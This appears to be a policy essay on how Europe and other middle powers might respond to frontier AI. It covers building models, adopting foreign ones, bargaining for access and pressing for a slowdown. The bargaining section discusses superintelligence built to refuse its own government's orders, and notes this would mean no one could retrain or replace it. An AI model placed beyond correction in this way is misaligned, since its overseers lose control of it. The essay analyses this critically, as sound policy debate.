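A reader defended the Europe 2031 scenario by comparing it to a fire alarm, which does a different job from a fire-safety report. The reader also quoted the authors' explanation of their focus, published before Weiler's response. Europe 2031 acknowledges a serious chance that advanced AI goes badly wrong, possibly causing human extinction, but it focuses on European power because its authors think Europe needs leverage to do anything about the other risks. Weiler replied that European power and those risks cannot be separated so neatly. If Europe gains its leverage by building data centres for American companies, it may strengthen the companies whose power it wants to limit.

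Frederike Kaltheuner, a technology policy researcher, says the scenario depends on a chain of premises. AI has to spread through the economy in years rather than decades. The frontier companies' lead has to last and be valuable both to them and to the countries that use their models. Europe also has to succeed in robotics, where Amazon already operates more than a million industrial robots. The scenario describes how Europe would suffer if it ignored these premises and they were true. It leaves out the risk that they are false and that Europe, by acting on them, spends enormous sums, becomes more dependent on three American cloud companies and damages public trust in its institutions.

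Running 55 gigawatts of data centres continuously would take about 480 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than Germany consumed in 2024. Kaltheuner also doubts that the proposed coalition would hold together, because its members would compete for the same scarce chips.

Kaltheuner's most damaging objection is that guarantees of access may not hold. In the scenario, the United States halves Europe's compute as soon as supplies run short, and it is hard to see why a promise would stop it. The events of June support this objection, because Washington cut off foreign nationals wherever they were, and German users would have lost access even through a data centre in Frankfurt. A government with jurisdiction over the data centre could perhaps seize the chips and run other models on them, but that is a different plan from the proposed guarantees.

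The criticism is less convincing where it relies on how fast other models are catching up now. Kaltheuner notes that their gap with the frontier has shrunk to three or four months on average, so a lasting lead would break with the trend. But if the leaders accelerate, the gap in capability can grow even while the lag in months stays the same. Kaltheuner is right that the scenario depends on such an acceleration, but there is more evidence for it now than a year ago.

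### Building a frontier model

A state with its own frontier model would not have to worry about American export orders and could decide for itself what the model may do. Given how long building takes, there is time to do this on a ten-year timeline but hardly any on a three-year one, and the gigafactory delays have already used up some of that time.

Joint projects let EU members pool money and chips that none could afford alone, but they can be slow. The gigafactory programme involves 18 member states and has already lost months waiting for several of them to approve budgets. A smaller coalition could decide faster, but it would still need American hardware. The EU itself has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to supply the gigafactories. An outsider that builds its own model on imported chips still depends on foreign suppliers, but this is safer than depending on a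 foreign model, because a supplier cannot switch off chips it has already delivered as easily as it can switch off a model.

A cheaper aim is partial self-reliance. Kaltheuner suggests that Europe could train smaller models from scratch, adapt near-frontier open models, or do both as a hedge. In early 2026, open models were about four months behind closed ones. With that gap, a state that lost all access to American models would fall back by roughly four months. If no new open models appeared, it would be ten months behind after half a year, and that lag would mean a larger gap in capability if the leaders were accelerating.

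Such a backup also needs chips that the United States does not control. European cloud companies hesitate to buy chips because they have too few customers, and customers go to American companies because the European ones have too few chips. Kaltheuner argues that governments could solve this by becoming the first large customers. But the ransomware wave in *Europe 2031* illustrates the risk of making people use European models every day. A hospital that has to use a weaker model for its cyber defences is less safe every day. It could instead keep that model in reserve, which would help only when the better one becomes unavailable.

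### Using other people's models well

A state can adopt frontier AI, as Leicht and Ball recommend, without catching up with anyone. Adoption brings benefits on almost any timeline, though more slowly in a country that must first retrain workers and rewrite regulations. Europe 2031 complains that data protection rules bar most European civil servants from using frontier models at all. A government could lift that restriction in months.

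Adoption leaves the user exposed to whoever sells the models. Kaltheuner points out that a country keeps only the value left after the seller takes its share. The size of that share depends on the alternatives. Suppose the best American model is worth €100 a month to a small company and a free Chinese model is worth €85. The company will pay at most €15 a month for the American model, so it keeps most of the benefit. If self-improving AI makes the American model worth €1,000 a month and the free one is still worth €85, the seller can charge up to €915.

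Adopting foreign models is a good strategy as long as several developers have similar capabilities, which is also when a state has the least to fear from starting late. The strategy weakens if one country pulls far ahead, because access is then more valuable and the leader has more reason to withhold it. An outsider that has already reorganised its economy around the leader's models would also suffer more from losing them than one that had adopted them slowly.

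### Bargaining for access

Some outsiders make products that the leaders cannot do without, such as Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese chips and South Korean memory. In a plan for middle powers that Forethought published, Tom Davidson urges these states to use that leverage while it lasts. He expects the United States to build superintelligence and, by default, to become so rich that it might produce 99% of world output.

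In the first stage of the plan, middle powers would try to stay useful and hard to cut off. They would host data centres for American companies, invest in those companies, adopt their AI widely and support American foreign policy. In return, they would insist on the same commercial terms that American customers get and comparable access for their armed forces. If Washington refused, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking machines to China instead. Davidson admits that this is far outside what governments would consider today.

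Davidson also considers what happens if the United States breaks the deal once it has superintelligence and no longer needs its allies. One suggestion, which he credits to the AI Futures Project, is to install kill switches in American data centres that allies could use if they lost access.

The second stage is a fallback in case middle powers become too weak to bargain. Before that happens, they would demand that superintelligence be designed to refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty, even on the US government's orders. The United States could still grow far richer than everyone else. Davidson thinks the US might accept, because conquering its allies is not an important American goal and accepting would gain their cooperation.

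This second stage looks much less practical than the first. To bind itself reliably, the United States would have to make it impossible for any future government to retrain the AI, replace it or destroy the computers it runs on. That would permanently hand military and political power to the AI. Other countries would also find it extremely hard to check that the commitment was binding. Davidson compares the task to predicting who would win a civil war, which no inspection of a training run could establish. He also recommends a more modest version, which is to demand openness now about the rules that military AI follows.

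Threatening to cut off supplies works better the sooner the other side would feel the effects. A ban on selling lithography machines takes years to affect AI models, because chip factories keep the machines they already have. ASML's bargaining position would therefore be stronger if superintelligence were ten years away than if it were three, unless the company also stopped servicing machines it had already sold.

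Chips and memory give much faster leverage. If Nvidia had delivered nothing throughout 2026, the world would have had only about 40% of the compute it will now have. So Taiwan and South Korea could do more than the Netherlands to slow a leader within three years, but they are less likely to try because they depend more on American protection.

A threat to side with China could also provoke the response it is meant to prevent. Europe 2031 ends with Washington moving to take control of ASML because Europe is drifting towards Beijing. A unique supplier can be both a bargaining asset and a liability, because the leader gains more from controlling it than from controlling anyone else. A reader of Weiler's response nevertheless found it odd that the scenario treats Europe's best asset as a liability. A coalition would make seizure harder and a threat more credible, provided its members refused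 separate deals.

States without such a supplier have less to offer. The Gulf states have money and electricity, India has a very large market, and Britain has testers whom the developers have found useful. These states can get good terms while American companies are competing for customers and sites, but their assets would not stop a government from restricting access once it had decided that access was a matter of national security.

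### Asking the leaders to slow down

Outsiders could also try to delay superintelligence, for example by supporting the AI Futures Project's proposed deal to postpone it to 2040. Even an outsider that never builds a frontier model has reason to want this, because it would have more time to adopt AI, protect its infrastructure and negotiate. It would also be in danger if a leader lost control of its AI, yet it has no say in how many precautions the leader takes.

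Restraint is most valuable on a short timeline. In the short-tailed forecast used earlier for illustration, an eight-year programme that starts in 2027 has a 4% chance of being ready before AGI. If diplomacy created a 5% chance of delaying AGI until 2040, the programme's chance would rise to about 9%. No plausible increase in the programme's budget would help as much. The gain would be smaller if the deal also limited what the outsider could build.

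Outsiders cannot make the leaders agree to a slowdown, and neither Washington nor Beijing has shown much interest in one. But outsiders could help the two reach and enforce an agreement. A coalition of middle powers could mediate, which Europe 2031 suggests might become its most important role. It could also supply inspectors whom each side would distrust less than the other's. States that make chips and chipmaking machines could use their bargaining power to enforce limits, by supplying only countries that accept them.

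Davidson wants middle powers to demand a slowdown if the United States is about to dominate everyone, but he expects the United States to refuse if the risk of losing control of AI seems low. He notes that alerting more governments to superintelligence might bring it sooner, because some would start investing in it. Weiler has a similar concern about a European build-out. An outsider that asks for restraint while building as fast as it can will have trouble persuading anyone.

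### Choosing when nobody knows the date

Some of the four strategies will become less useful sooner than others, and a state that is unsure when superintelligence will arrive should start with those, even if it considers another more important. Bargaining comes first, because a state's leverage shrinks as the leaders pull ahead. A promise of access, or a say in how military AI works, will be easier to obtain in 2027 than after one country has superintelligence. Efforts at restraint are urgent for the same reason.

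A state can wait longer before investing heavily in a frontier model, as in the earlier example of staged investment. If superintelligence turns out to be ten years away, a state that secured only sites and electricity at first will have lost a year or two of that time.

A modest backup is worth having whenever superintelligence arrives, because its value depends on the chance of being cut off. Suppose, with invented figures, that each year there is a 5% chance of the EU losing access to the best American models for a long time, and that this would cost its economy €300 billion. A backup that halved the damage would be worth €7.5 billion a year, whether superintelligence came in 2029 or 2045. The true chance may differ, but after June 2026 a European government can hardly put it at zero.

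Adoption also makes sense on almost every timeline, but the faster an economy comes to rely on foreign AI, the larger the backup it needs. Public services could reduce the risk of this reliance by making sure they can switch between models, which would also help them negotiate lower prices.

Some of these options conflict. A state that threatened to supply China would struggle to persuade American companies to build tens of gigawatts of data centres on its territory, because they are unlikely to invest where they expect a break with Washington. A joint frontier programme would compete for money and chips with the data centres needed for adoption. Most outsiders can afford adoption with a backup, and can press for restraint at the same time. Adding a frontier programme is reasonable only for a group of states that can afford to lose the money and has reason to think it has ten years.
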